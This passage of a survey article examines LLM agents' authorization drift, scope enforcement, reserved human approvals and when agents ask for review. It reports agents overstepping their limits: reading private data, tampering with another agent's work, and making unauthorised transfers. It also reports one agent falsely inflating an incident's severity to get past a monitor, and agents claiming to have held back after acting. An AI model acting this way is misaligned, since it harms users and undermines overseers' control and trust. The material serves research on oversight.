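Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, reported much higher rates in November. Each of the 648 tasks in their Authorization Drift Benchmark offers a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no authority to take. "Drift" means that the agent exceeds its authority while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker involved. It may read data it shouldn't, use a forbidden tool, expand the task, or continue after it should have stopped. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has the contact record it needs, but searches private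 customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

The results cover 13 models. This selection shows the pattern:

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
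| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |

The six most capable models drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama-4-Maverick almost never drifted, but it also rarely finished a task. Ministral-3-14B had a middling completion rate but was the most likely of the 13 models to finish a task within its authority.

These percentages come from a stress test and do not measure how often drift happens in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues first tried each task on two models, and a task passed their automatic check only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. They also placed hints in the results of permitted tool calls to make an unauthorised next step seem natural. The newest Claude model they tested, Sonnet 4.6, is older than the Sonnet 5 in AuthorizationBench.

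The agents could usually have avoided drifting beyond their authority. On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by one of eight models completed the work within its authority, though this doesn't mean that every model could have. A human reviewer who checked 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that some runs may have been counted as avoidable drift when the agent had no good alternative.

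Cao and colleagues found that drift rose with task completion, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overstepping across their 24 configurations. The difference probably comes from the models and task design. Completion rates in the drift benchmark range from 27% to 93%. In AuthorizationBench, three of the four models finish about 95% of tasks, so there is little variation in completion for overstepping to correlate with. The lowest completion rate there, 61%, is from a Gemini configuration that often kept exploring until it ran out of steps, which is a different problem from being unable to do the work.

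The drift benchmark also puts opportunities to overstep after permitted steps, so a weak model that gets stuck early never reaches them. Its low drift rate reflects this lack of opportunity more than restraint. More capable models get further and have more chances to overstep. Among models competent enough to finish, completion rate is a poor guide to how well they respect limits. Two Qwen models in the table complete almost the same share of tasks, but one drifts in 43% of runs and the other in 61%.

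For the same reason, a lower drift rate is not always an improvement. An agent can stay within its €400 limit by never rebooking anyone. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B in a framework that plans the work before carrying it out, drift fell from 61% to 8%, but completion among the runs that stayed within their authority also fell, from 94% to 23%.

### Whether enforcing scope prevents harm

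Kanchi studied what leads agents to overstep and what happens when software blocks them. The experiments paired two agents built on the same model. Each had its own work, but the platform also let it change the other's.

In a simulated software release, three models never interfered with the other agent's work when their list of suggested actions omitted interference, even though they still had the tool for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs when the list included interference and stated its payoff, and the agents' rewards put them in competition. Leaving forbidden actions off the list is an easy precaution for actions an agent should never take. It doesn't suit purchases a person might approve, such as the €520 ticket, because if the system hides every fare above €400, the agent cannot ask a person to approve one.

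Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of their 100 combined runs. About 88% of their explanations cited harm or unfairness, and only about 28% cited ownership or scope. So they may still overstep when doing so would help someone, such as by spending an extra €120 without permission to get a consultant to her meeting.

To test enforcement, Kanchi gave two agents one security incident each to resolve before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, and the schedule left enough time for both to succeed. Without enforcement, agents built on Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. Kanchi then added a monitor that refused any action on an incident assigned to someone else. Enforcing scope this way made tampering impossible, and missed deadlines also fell to zero.

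A version that used a second language model as the judge also blocked all the tampering, but one deadline was still missed because an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident and took the slot from the other incident. The agent had the authority to change that severity, so neither the judge nor the monitor was designed to stop it. They checked only whose incident the agent was changing, not whether the new severity was true.

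The booking agent could get around its limit in the same way. If the company allowed €600 for medical emergencies and let the agent fill in the reason for travel, the agent could report a false emergency and Cedar would permit the €520 ticket. To prevent this, the company would have to get the reason from the consultant or another source that the agent cannot edit.

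## When policy reserves the decision for a person

A higher spending limit would have let the booking agent buy the €520 ticket, but more permission doesn't help when a rule reserves the decision for a person. In the chemotherapy example from Sato's September draft, the agent already has permission to start the patient's next cycle, but the system stops it until the oncologist approves.

### Why a capable agent may still have to wait

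One reason to reserve a decision for a person is accountability. If treatment goes wrong, a medical board can question the doctor who approved it and withdraw her licence, but it can't do either to an agent. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers about agents in US healthcare. One participant said surgeons are cautious about such tools because "at the end of the day, they are on the hook".

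A second opinion also matters more when nobody can undo the action. Sato's draft lets an organisation mark a type of action as irreversible and require a person to confirm it, even where policy permits the agent to take it. In other cases the law specifies who must decide, and the organisation can't leave the decision to its agent, however well the agent performs.

Some decisions depend on values, so two doctors can agree on every fact about two patients and still disagree about who should get the last intensive care bed. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) uses a benchmark built on such choices. Each case has a target ethical attribute, and a system scores well if its choice matches that attribute. Even if a model becomes very good at this, someone still has to pick the attribute, and patients can reasonably expect that person to answer for it.

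### The case against reserving decisions

The obvious objection is that a person may replace a good decision with a worse one. Suppose a fraction e of an agent's proposals are wrong. A reviewer catches a fraction c of the wrong ones and mistakenly blocks a fraction f of the right ones. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If an agent gets 2% of its proposals wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those errors but spoils 2% of the correct proposals, review raises the error rate from 2% to about 3%. The objection to review is stronger for better agents, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct proposals to spoil.

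However, this formula treats all errors as equally bad, and they rarely are. Out of 1,000 payments, this reviewer would stop 10 wrong ones and block about 20 good ones. If each wrong payment loses €10,000 and each blocked one costs €50 in phone calls and delay, she saves €100,000 at a cost of about €1,000, plus her own time. This argument is weaker where a wrong refusal does serious harm, as when a reviewer blocks treatment that a patient needs. There, an organisation can reserve only refusals for a person and let the agent approve on its own.

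Accountability and contested values can justify a rule that keeps a person in charge even when the agent is more accurate, but the organisation should know how many extra errors it is accepting. If accuracy was the only reason for the rule, the organisation should drop it once tests show the agent does better alone.

Kim and colleagues found that feedback from clinicians raised their system's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60% without making any of its correct assessments wrong. The clinicians fixed a third of the errors, and f in the formula was zero. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, because a system that is wrong 60% of the time has far more room for improvement.

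### Permit, deny or defer

For a reserved decision, an enforcement point needs the third answer, which *Agentao* calls "prompt" and *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) calls "defer". This answer holds the action until something changes, usually because a person has approved it. For example, if a company requires approval for payments of €10,000 or more and its agent proposes to pay an invoice for €12,500, the enforcement point holds the payment until a person approves it.

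1. Faramesh converts the proposal into a standard form containing the actor, operation, target and parameters, and leaves out the agent's reasoning. Differently worded proposals for the same payment should produce the same form. Faramesh then computes a hash, a short code that identifies the form.
2. The enforcement point evaluates the form, A, against the company's policies, P, and the current state, S. The state includes spending so far and any approvals. It contains no approval for this payment, so the outcome is DEFER.
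3. Faramesh suspends the payment and a manager approves it. Her approval does not release the money. It adds a fact to the state, which becomes S′.
4. The enforcement point evaluates the same payment again, using A, P and S′. The policy now finds the approval, and the outcome is PERMIT if nothing else stands in the way.
5. The payment system accepts the payment only with a signed permit tied to its hash. If the agent changes the amount, the hash changes and the permit no longer matches.

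The second evaluation matters because things can change while the manager is deciding. If the company blocks the supplier in the meantime, an approval that released the money directly would bypass the block. In Faramesh, the second evaluation would return DENY. If the enforcement point fails or cannot find the policy it needs, the payment doesn't go through either.

Fatmi tested the mechanism on one workstation. The full check took less than 10 milliseconds for 95% of requests, and a million duplicate requests from 64 parallel workers never caused an action to run twice. The tests do not show whether a company has reserved the right decisions for a person. Fatmi also leaves open whom the system should ask and what that person should see.

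Sato's May draft uses Cedar to reserve the final step of a booking. In slightly shortened form, the rule is:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"FinalizeBooking",
  resource
) when { !context.human_approval_present };
```

The first booking attempt has no human approval, so the rule forbids it. Cedar has no defer outcome, so the full rule includes Sato's marker for sending a denial to a person. At the second check, `human_approval_present` should be true, so the forbid rule no longer applies, and the booking goes ahead if another rule permits it.

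However, Sato doesn't specify what sets that value to true after a plain approval. The draft explains how new information reaches Cedar only for the case where the approver attaches conditions. A developer who followed the text literally could build a system in which the second check fails for the same reason as the first. Faramesh avoids this problem because the approval becomes part of the state used to evaluate the policy.

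Sato specifies that if nobody answers, the system may never treat a decision reserved by policy as approved, although it may do so for some monitoring alerts.

### What deontic policies add

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a policy engine based on deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. AgenticRei's policies contain permissions and prohibitions, as Cedar's do, and also obligations, which are duties that follow from a permitted action. For example, a policy can allow an agent to install software on a company's machine but require it to notify the head of information security afterwards. AgenticRei sets a deadline for the notice and raises an alert if the agent misses it. A policy can also include a dispensation, which waives an obligation in stated circumstances.

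Requiring the agent to notify a person is a lighter alternative to reserving the decision. The security chief learns of every installation without having to approve each one. Notification suits reversible actions, but it would be a poor substitute for approving a chemotherapy cycle, since the oncologist would hear about it too late to stop it.

AgenticRei can also represent an approval as a signed credential. In one example, a company prohibits all exports of regulated data, but a second rule permits an export if the agent presents a credential from the company's compliance authority. A third rule gives that permission priority over the prohibition. The policy names the authority, so a credential from anyone else doesn't count. This is useful for reserved decisions because a yes-or-no value such as Sato's `human_approval_present` doesn't specify who must approve.

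Cedar could express this export policy by forbidding exports unless the request carries a credential from a named issuer, so Joshi and colleagues go too far in saying that simpler engines can't. AgenticRei's advantage is that the compliance team can add an exception without rewriting the company-wide prohibition, and an auditor can see which rule takes priority.

The engine also has no defer outcome. It refuses an agent without the credential, and somebody has to know to seek approval. A company would need to combine these policies with something like Faramesh's suspended state. AgenticRei is still a prototype, and it checks only whether the credential's issuer is on a trusted list, without verifying the signature.

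### Clinical decisions

Several US states reserve for clinicians the decision to deny insurance coverage because care is not medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on that ground, though insurers may still use AI in the process. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 815, forbids companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review these denials individually and use independent medical judgement.

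These laws are narrower than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems in general. They are also one-sided, in that California requires a clinician to make any decision to refuse treatment but not a decision to approve it. This largely answers the objection that human review can make decisions worse, since a hurried reviewer cannot take away treatment that the software has approved.

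The laws also show how much depends on the way people classify a task. Doctors' offices often have to ask an insurer to approve treatment in advance, a process called prior authorisation. One participant in the study by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues described it as a popular use for agents because it generally doesn't involve patient safety. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes agents that already send submissions to insurers without a person starting each one. That may be reasonable for an agent that fills in the doctor's request. An agent that refuses the request on the insurer's behalf is part of the same administrative process, but its decision can leave a patient without treatment.

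Almost every participant said that current systems for clinical work need continuing human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". These systems can still save a lot of time under oversight. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's work from fifteen minutes to five per patient, with the clinician reviewing the settings before they take effect.

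Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also describe a problem with using accountability to justify such reviews. Under US malpractice law, a doctor can be liable both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. A hospital could therefore reserve a decision for a doctor mainly so that she takes the blame. Reserving it makes sense only if she also has the information and time to decide differently, which a rule naming her does not guarantee.

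The researchers interviewed twenty people, some of them found through referrals, so the study cannot show how common these arrangements are. The interviews ended in December 2025, and models have improved since then. But a more accurate model does not by itself change who is liable, so liability is a less dated reason for reserving decisions than the errors participants complained about.

In Sato's chemotherapy example, the agent must start the step before the oncologist's approval expires, but it may finish afterward. If she allows 48 hours and the agent starts in the 47th hour, it may complete the step. If it starts in the 49th, it can no longer rely on her conditions to pass the policy check.

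Kim and colleagues designed a team of AI agents to refer cases onward. Their system gives agents roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and places them in three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning and whether to escalate the case. If any agent recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept or return it. A final agent combines the opinions. The system can also ask a human clinician to review a case.

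It did better than the other methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. On the benchmark about ethical choices in triage, it scored 62.0% using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the next best method scored 57.1%.

The system often requested human review even when its agents were highly confident. In cases where it requested a clinician despite confidence above 0.90, the agents had mostly rated the risk as high or critical. Even when an agent rates its answer as very likely correct, the harm from an error may be too great to go ahead without a doctor.

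However, the agents rate the risk themselves, so a clinician may never see a case they underrate. Kim and colleagues tested this weakness by adding agents instructed to play down risk and avoid escalation. Safety scores fell as the number of these agents rose, but stayed above those of two rival systems. A hospital rule that sends every discharge to a doctor would not depend on the agents' ratings.

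### Payments and credit decisions

Companies commonly require two people for a large payment. One enters it and the other releases it, so neither can send the money alone. This protects against fraud and mistakes.

If a clerk asks an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it herself, the record shows two parties even though the clerk controlled both steps. The policy should require the approver to be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. For the same reason, a second agent should not count as a second person if the same clerk can instruct it. Both conditions are easy to check if the payment request records who started the work. In Faramesh, the policy could require the state to contain two separate approvals before it permits the payment.

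Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes entirely on its own and that have legal or similarly serious consequences for an individual, such as the refusal of a loan. It usually does not apply to an agent paying a company's invoice.

Article 22 allows an organisation to automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the individual, if a law authorises it, or if the individual explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the individual can still ask for a person to step in, and can give their own view and contest the outcome. In these cases the human decision may come after the automated one, so the bank needs a way to reopen a refusal as well as a way to pause agents beforehand.

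A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person gives the final approval. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be the decision if a lender relied on it heavily. If a bank's loan officer always follows an agent's recommendation, that recommendation could also count as the decision.

### Three invoices of €4,000

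The company described earlier requires approval for payments of €10,000 or more. A supplier sends it three invoices for €4,000 each. The agent pays them one at a time, and because each payment is below the threshold, the company pays €12,000 without anyone approving it.

The supplier may have split the bill to avoid review, or it may invoice every week. Either way, the rule fails because it checks each amount separately, as did the €400 fare limit that allowed two €260 tickets. Fatmi's policies can also use cumulative spending, which is part of the state, so the company could defer a payment if it would bring the supplier's unapproved total over the past 30 days to €10,000 or more.

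| Invoice | Unapproved total before | Total with this invoice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €4,000 | Permit |
| Second | €4,000 | €8,000 | Permit |
| Third | €8,000 | €12,000 | Defer |

The manager now sees the third invoice, but the company has already paid €8,000. The rule limits how much the company can pay a supplier without review, but it doesn't ensure that someone reviews the whole purchase in advance. If the three invoices belong to one order, it would be better to approve the order before the first payment.

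The company also has to decide what happens to the total after an approval. If every payment still counts, even a €20 invoice will need approval until the earlier ones fall outside the 30-day period. If the total returns to zero, the manager's approval of one invoice clears two others that she may never have seen. Counting only unapproved payments avoids both problems. After she approves the third invoice, the total stays at €8,000. The agent can then pay another €1,500 without asking, but not another €2,000. If she reviews all three invoices, the total can fall to zero.

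Simultaneous payments can bypass the rule. In Fatmi's design, the running total rises only after the enforcement point has permitted a payment. If the agent submits all three invoices at once, the enforcement point may check each against a total of €0 and permit them all. To prevent this, the enforcement point should set aside the €4,000 as soon as it permits a payment, or handle each supplier's payments one at a time.

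Faramesh's protection against duplicates doesn't solve this. It runs an action with a given hash only once, unless policy allows repeats. If the standard form includes the invoice number, the three payments have different hashes and all go through. If it omits the number, they have the same hash, so Faramesh would pay the first and wrongly treat the others as duplicates.

A supplier can also appear under two names or change its bank account, so the company needs a reliable supplier record that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, the total will restart whenever the agent creates a new entry for the same supplier.

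### How rules that reserve decisions go wrong

A rule can reserve the wrong decisions. The high-stakes list in Sato's September draft, which no organisation can shorten, also covers aviation and nuclear decisions. The aviation entry includes crew scheduling, so an airline would have to send even a simple swap between two rested pilots to someone in the most senior group of approvers. The list does not include a transfer that empties a company's bank account, so the company would have to add it.

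Categories can also miss new cases. A hospital that reserves access to "health records" may later create a separate type for children's cancer records and forget to update the rule. AgenticRei handles this by reasoning about classes, so every rule about health records applies to the new type automatically, as long as someone has correctly declared it to be a kind of health record.

A threshold for reviewing payments can be too low or too high. Suppose checking a payment costs €15 in staff time, 0.5% of payments are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, review is worth its cost for payments above 15 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8), or €3,750. With a €500 threshold, the company would spend €15 to check a €500 payment and save only €2 on average. With a €10,000 threshold, it would skip worthwhile checks on payments between €3,750 and €10,000. A low threshold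 also gives the reviewer more work, and they may then catch a smaller share of errors.

The size of a payment is only a rough guide to the harm it could cause. A €50 payment to a company under sanctions could cause more trouble than a €20,000 payment to the usual landlord. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, argues that agents need a uniform way to express how much assurance an action requires before it proceeds. For payments, the levels could be no review for a familiar small bill, one approver for a new supplier, and two for a large transfer.

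Even a sensible threshold can shift over time. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in financial services in which teams gradually relax confirmation requirements and let an agent do more on its own. Eventually a cautious pilot has the authority of a high-risk system, although nobody decided to grant it. US bank guidance SR 26-2 excludes agentic AI, so each bank has to guard against this itself. A simple precaution is to let only a named person change the threshold, and to make sure that person sees how far it has already moved.

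Rules that need judgement to apply are the hardest to enforce. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve any "significant" change to treatment. Somebody has to decide whether moving an infusion from Tuesday to Thursday is significant. If the agent decides, the doctor's involvement depends on the agent's judgement, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

One of the two ways Sato's draft detects high-stakes actions has this problem. It uses a classifier to check whether the agent's description of its goal falls into a reserved category, so an agent that described a change of dose as "updating the schedule" might get past it. The other method uses a fixed label on the type of action, so it works whatever the agent writes.

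The hospital could replace "significant" with conditions that software can check, such as any change of drug or dose, or any delay of more than two days. The oncologist would then receive some trivial requests, and a serious change that nobody had thought to list would still go ahead without review.

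## When the agent itself asks for review

Nobody can list in advance every situation in which an agent should doubt its own plan, the way a hospital can write a rule that sends every change of dose to a doctor. So in Sato's third case, the agent has to notice its own doubt and ask for review. How much doubt should prompt a request depends on how serious a mistake would be and how good the person's answer is likely to be.

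### When asking is worth its cost

Suppose a motorway closure delays a lorry carrying a refrigerated load. A logistics agent proposes to reroute it through another depot and estimates a 95% probability that this is the right decision. If the decision is wrong, the load spoils and the company loses €40,000. Asking the dispatcher costs €150, counting her time and the extra delay.

Let p be the probability that the agent is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of asking. An agent that acts alone has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. An agent that asks a perfect reviewer pays c and avoids the loss. Asking therefore pays when

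(1 − p)L > c

For the refrigerated load, the expected loss (1 − p)L is 0.05 × €40,000, or €2,000, so the agent should ask. For an ordinary parcel worth €200, the same 5% chance of error gives an expected loss of €10, so the agent should act.

| Decision | Probability the agent reports | Loss if wrong | Expected loss by its own estimate | Cost of asking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerated load | 95% | €40,000 | €2,000 | €150 | Asks |
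| Ordinary parcel | 95% | €200 | €10 | €150 | Acts |
| Refrigerated load, overconfident agent | 99.8% | €40,000 | €80 | €150 | Acts, wrongly |

The agent in the last row is also right only 95% of the time, but it reports 99.8%. It applies the rule correctly to a bad estimate, and the company loses €2,000 on average to save €150. The opposite mistake is cheaper here. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time but reports 95% would spend €150 to avoid an expected loss of €40.

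The rule implies that an agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − c/L, which is about 99.6% for the refrigerated load and 25% for the parcel. If a company sets one threshold for all its shipments, say 90%, the agent will make some risky reroutes without asking and interrupt the dispatcher needlessly about parcels. The agent also has to know L and c. It may not know what is in the lorry, so the company should supply these figures.

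Real reviewers miss things. If the dispatcher catches only a share r of the agent's errors, asking pays when

r(1 − p)L > c

The agent should still ask about the refrigerated load as long as the reviewer catches more than 7.5% of errors. Her catch rate matters more when the stakes are moderate. For a load worth €5,000, the expected loss is €250, so asking would be worth the €150 cost if she caught every error. If she catches only half, asking saves an average of €125, which is less than it costs.

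### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar choice in a more general form. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know exactly. It can act at once, which gives the human U; switch itself off, which gives her 0; or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Without her, the robot can only choose between acting and switching off on the basis of its average estimate, which is worth max(E[U], 0). In every possible case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as either alternative:

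E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If a correct reroute in the lorry example saves €5,000 compared with leaving the lorry in the queue, acting alone is worth 0.95 × €5,000 − 0.05 × €40,000, or €2,750. Waiting for a perfect dispatcher is worth €4,750, because she stops the bad reroutes and allows the good ones. The difference is €2,000, which equals (1 − p)L in the basic rule. The game leaves out the cost of asking, so c must be subtracted from that €2,000.

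The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it assigns no probability to U being negative, it expects the human to agree every time, so waiting gains it nothing. This is true even if its certainty is unjustified, which is why an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

Asking can also lose money when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the dispatcher blocks a share r of the bad reroutes but also a share f of the good ones. Asking then gains €2,000r − €4,750f, before subtracting the cost of asking. If she blocks half the bad reroutes and a tenth of the good ones, asking gains €525. If she instead blocks a quarter of the good ones, it loses about €190. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

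They then worked out the balance for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what her judgement adds, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, since normal distributions are often unrealistic, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

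These results show when a robot whose only goal is to benefit the human has reason to ask. They provide little evidence about whether an agent built on a language model will do so. In the game, the human is also the only source of information about what she wants. A logistics agent can often look things up, and if it could resolve its doubt by reading the depot's temperature records for a few cents, it should do that before spending €150 to consult the dispatcher.

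### Revising the estimate during the work

The rule uses a single value of p, but an agent learns more about its chances as it works. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), the agent faces the decision again at every step. A junior model works on a problem while the system keeps a running estimate of the probability that its final answer will be correct. When the estimate falls low enough, the junior model hands the problem to a senior one.

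The estimate follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply using odds. An agent that is 95% likely to succeed has odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the depot's first reply is a kind that occurs three times as often before failures as before successes. The odds fall to 19 to 3, or about 86%. A second, equally bad sign lowers them to 19 to 9, or about 68%. This multiplication assumes that the signs are independent once the outcome is fixed, so two messages copied from the same faulty database should not count twice. Shaikh acknowledges that real signals are correlated.

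In Shaikh's system, the signs come from the model's own output, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next words. They don't directly give the chance of success, because a model can assign high probability to every word it writes and still be wrong. The system has to learn how the signs relate to the chance of success from earlier runs whose outcomes are known.

Let B be the current estimate and q the probability that the senior model answers correctly. Comparing an immediate handover with finishing alone, the junior model should hand over when

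B < q − c/L + (cost of the remaining steps)/L

At the last step the final term is zero, so if the senior model is perfect, the threshold is again 1 − c/L. A less reliable senior model lowers the threshold. With q at 97% and the lorry's figures, it is about 96.6%, so an agent at 95% should hand over the decision. An agent at 98% should not, because it is more reliable than the senior model.

A third option is to take one more step to gather evidence and then decide. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold, though one that changes over time. This works well when the next step uses only computing time, but the model doesn't account for harm done before the decision. An agent that releases the lorry's slot at the original depot while waiting for better evidence may lose the option it was trying to evaluate.

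The proofs also show that the policy's extra cost depends on how closely the estimate matches real success rates, and that the policy fails mainly when predictions are "confidently wrong". In a test with a small coding model and a larger one from the same family, handing over to the larger model partway gave better results at equal cost than waiting for the small model to finish. The estimate also separated good answers from bad ones more reliably as the work went on.

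All of this concerns handing a decision to a stronger model rather than to a person. A stronger model might spot a flaw in the reroute, but it can't tell a booking agent which of two hotels the traveller means by "the usual".

### Noticing that something is missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice gaps of this kind. They took 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries, and removed, contradicted or made ambiguous three to five pieces of information in each. For example, one query asks for "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, but nothing defines "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that provides a missing fact only if the question targets it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

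The four models tested in April solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information from the start, and 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Queries, all information given | Queries, must decide to ask | Software, all information given | Software, must decide to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
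| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The design partly explains the drop. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so one with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching, whereas in an ordinary office the obvious guess is often right. The scores therefore measure the tested skill in isolation, but they are a poor guide to how often agents fail at everyday work.

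The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked questions and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more on database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This last pattern is the easiest for a designer to address, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could request review when the agent admits it is stuck.

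Most gaps appear only once the work has started. In the query tasks, Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description. A system that invites questions only at the start will miss most of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve a model's questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than the four above, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model then asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it had not trained on. Training only on database queries also improved its questions about software, and training only on software improved its questions about database queries. This suggests that the model learned something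 more general than which database terms to query.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had Muse Wonder 1.0 first at 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 50.3%. The leaderboard seems to use the same measure of success as the April results, but Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April at 24%, now scores 38%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in the testing, though such changes can't account for a rise to nearly 80%. Failing to ask for missing facts looks much less like a fixed limitation of these models than it did in the spring, although the leaders still fail at least a fifth of the tasks.

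### Asking before the step that cannot be undone

If every task in a benchmark has something missing, the benchmark can't show whether an agent also asks when nothing is missing. Liu and colleagues address this by pairing each sound task with a flawed counterpart and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

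Among 17 models available in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but held back on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. Gemini completed 90.5% of the sound tasks and held back on 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Which balance is preferable depends on L and c, so Gemini's suits parcels and that of Opus suits refrigerated loads.

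Under the basic rule, an agent should be quicker to ask when its action will change something, because a mistaken action usually causes a larger loss than a faulty report. The models did not adjust in this way, correctly holding back on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of flawed requests for information only.

Some agents failed because they raised a problem only after acting. In one task, the user wants a flight cancelled and a new one booked, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. Asking the traveller first would have taken a minute, but asking after the cancellation was of little use. AuthorizationBench has similar cases, in which agents asked only after they had overstepped. The booking system could prevent this by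 refusing to cancel a flight until the agent has found and held a replacement.

More information would not have prevented most of these mistakes. In the scenarios where the problem emerges during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the result that revealed the problem. In another task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing and then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. Three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough. For payments that large, requiring a person's approval is better than relying on the agent to ask for review.

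An agent that holds back from a harmful step also needs to tell the user. In 17.8% of the runs on flawed tasks, the agent avoided the harmful step but neither refused nor asked anything, which leaves the user with the silent stall that Sato warns of. In another 2.6%, it took the step and then told the user that it had held back.

It is unclear how much of this the autumn models have fixed. Liu and colleagues consider HiL-Bench comparable to only two of their eight scenarios, those with missing or ambiguous instructions. A model that has learned to ask what counts as a quick pit stop may still delete a file marked "do not delete" without asking.

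### Asking the question that changes the plan

Even an agent that asks freely may ask about the wrong things. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers, assigning nurses and routing vehicles. A simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, and the agent has to ask for them before it submits a plan. In one task, the agent plans the morning's rides for two vehicles. The records have vehicle 1 returning at 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00 today.

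Optimisation software can calculate what each hidden fact is worth. Tang and colleagues give a plan a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1. The value of learning a fact h is then

Δ = min over plans x of max(loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true)

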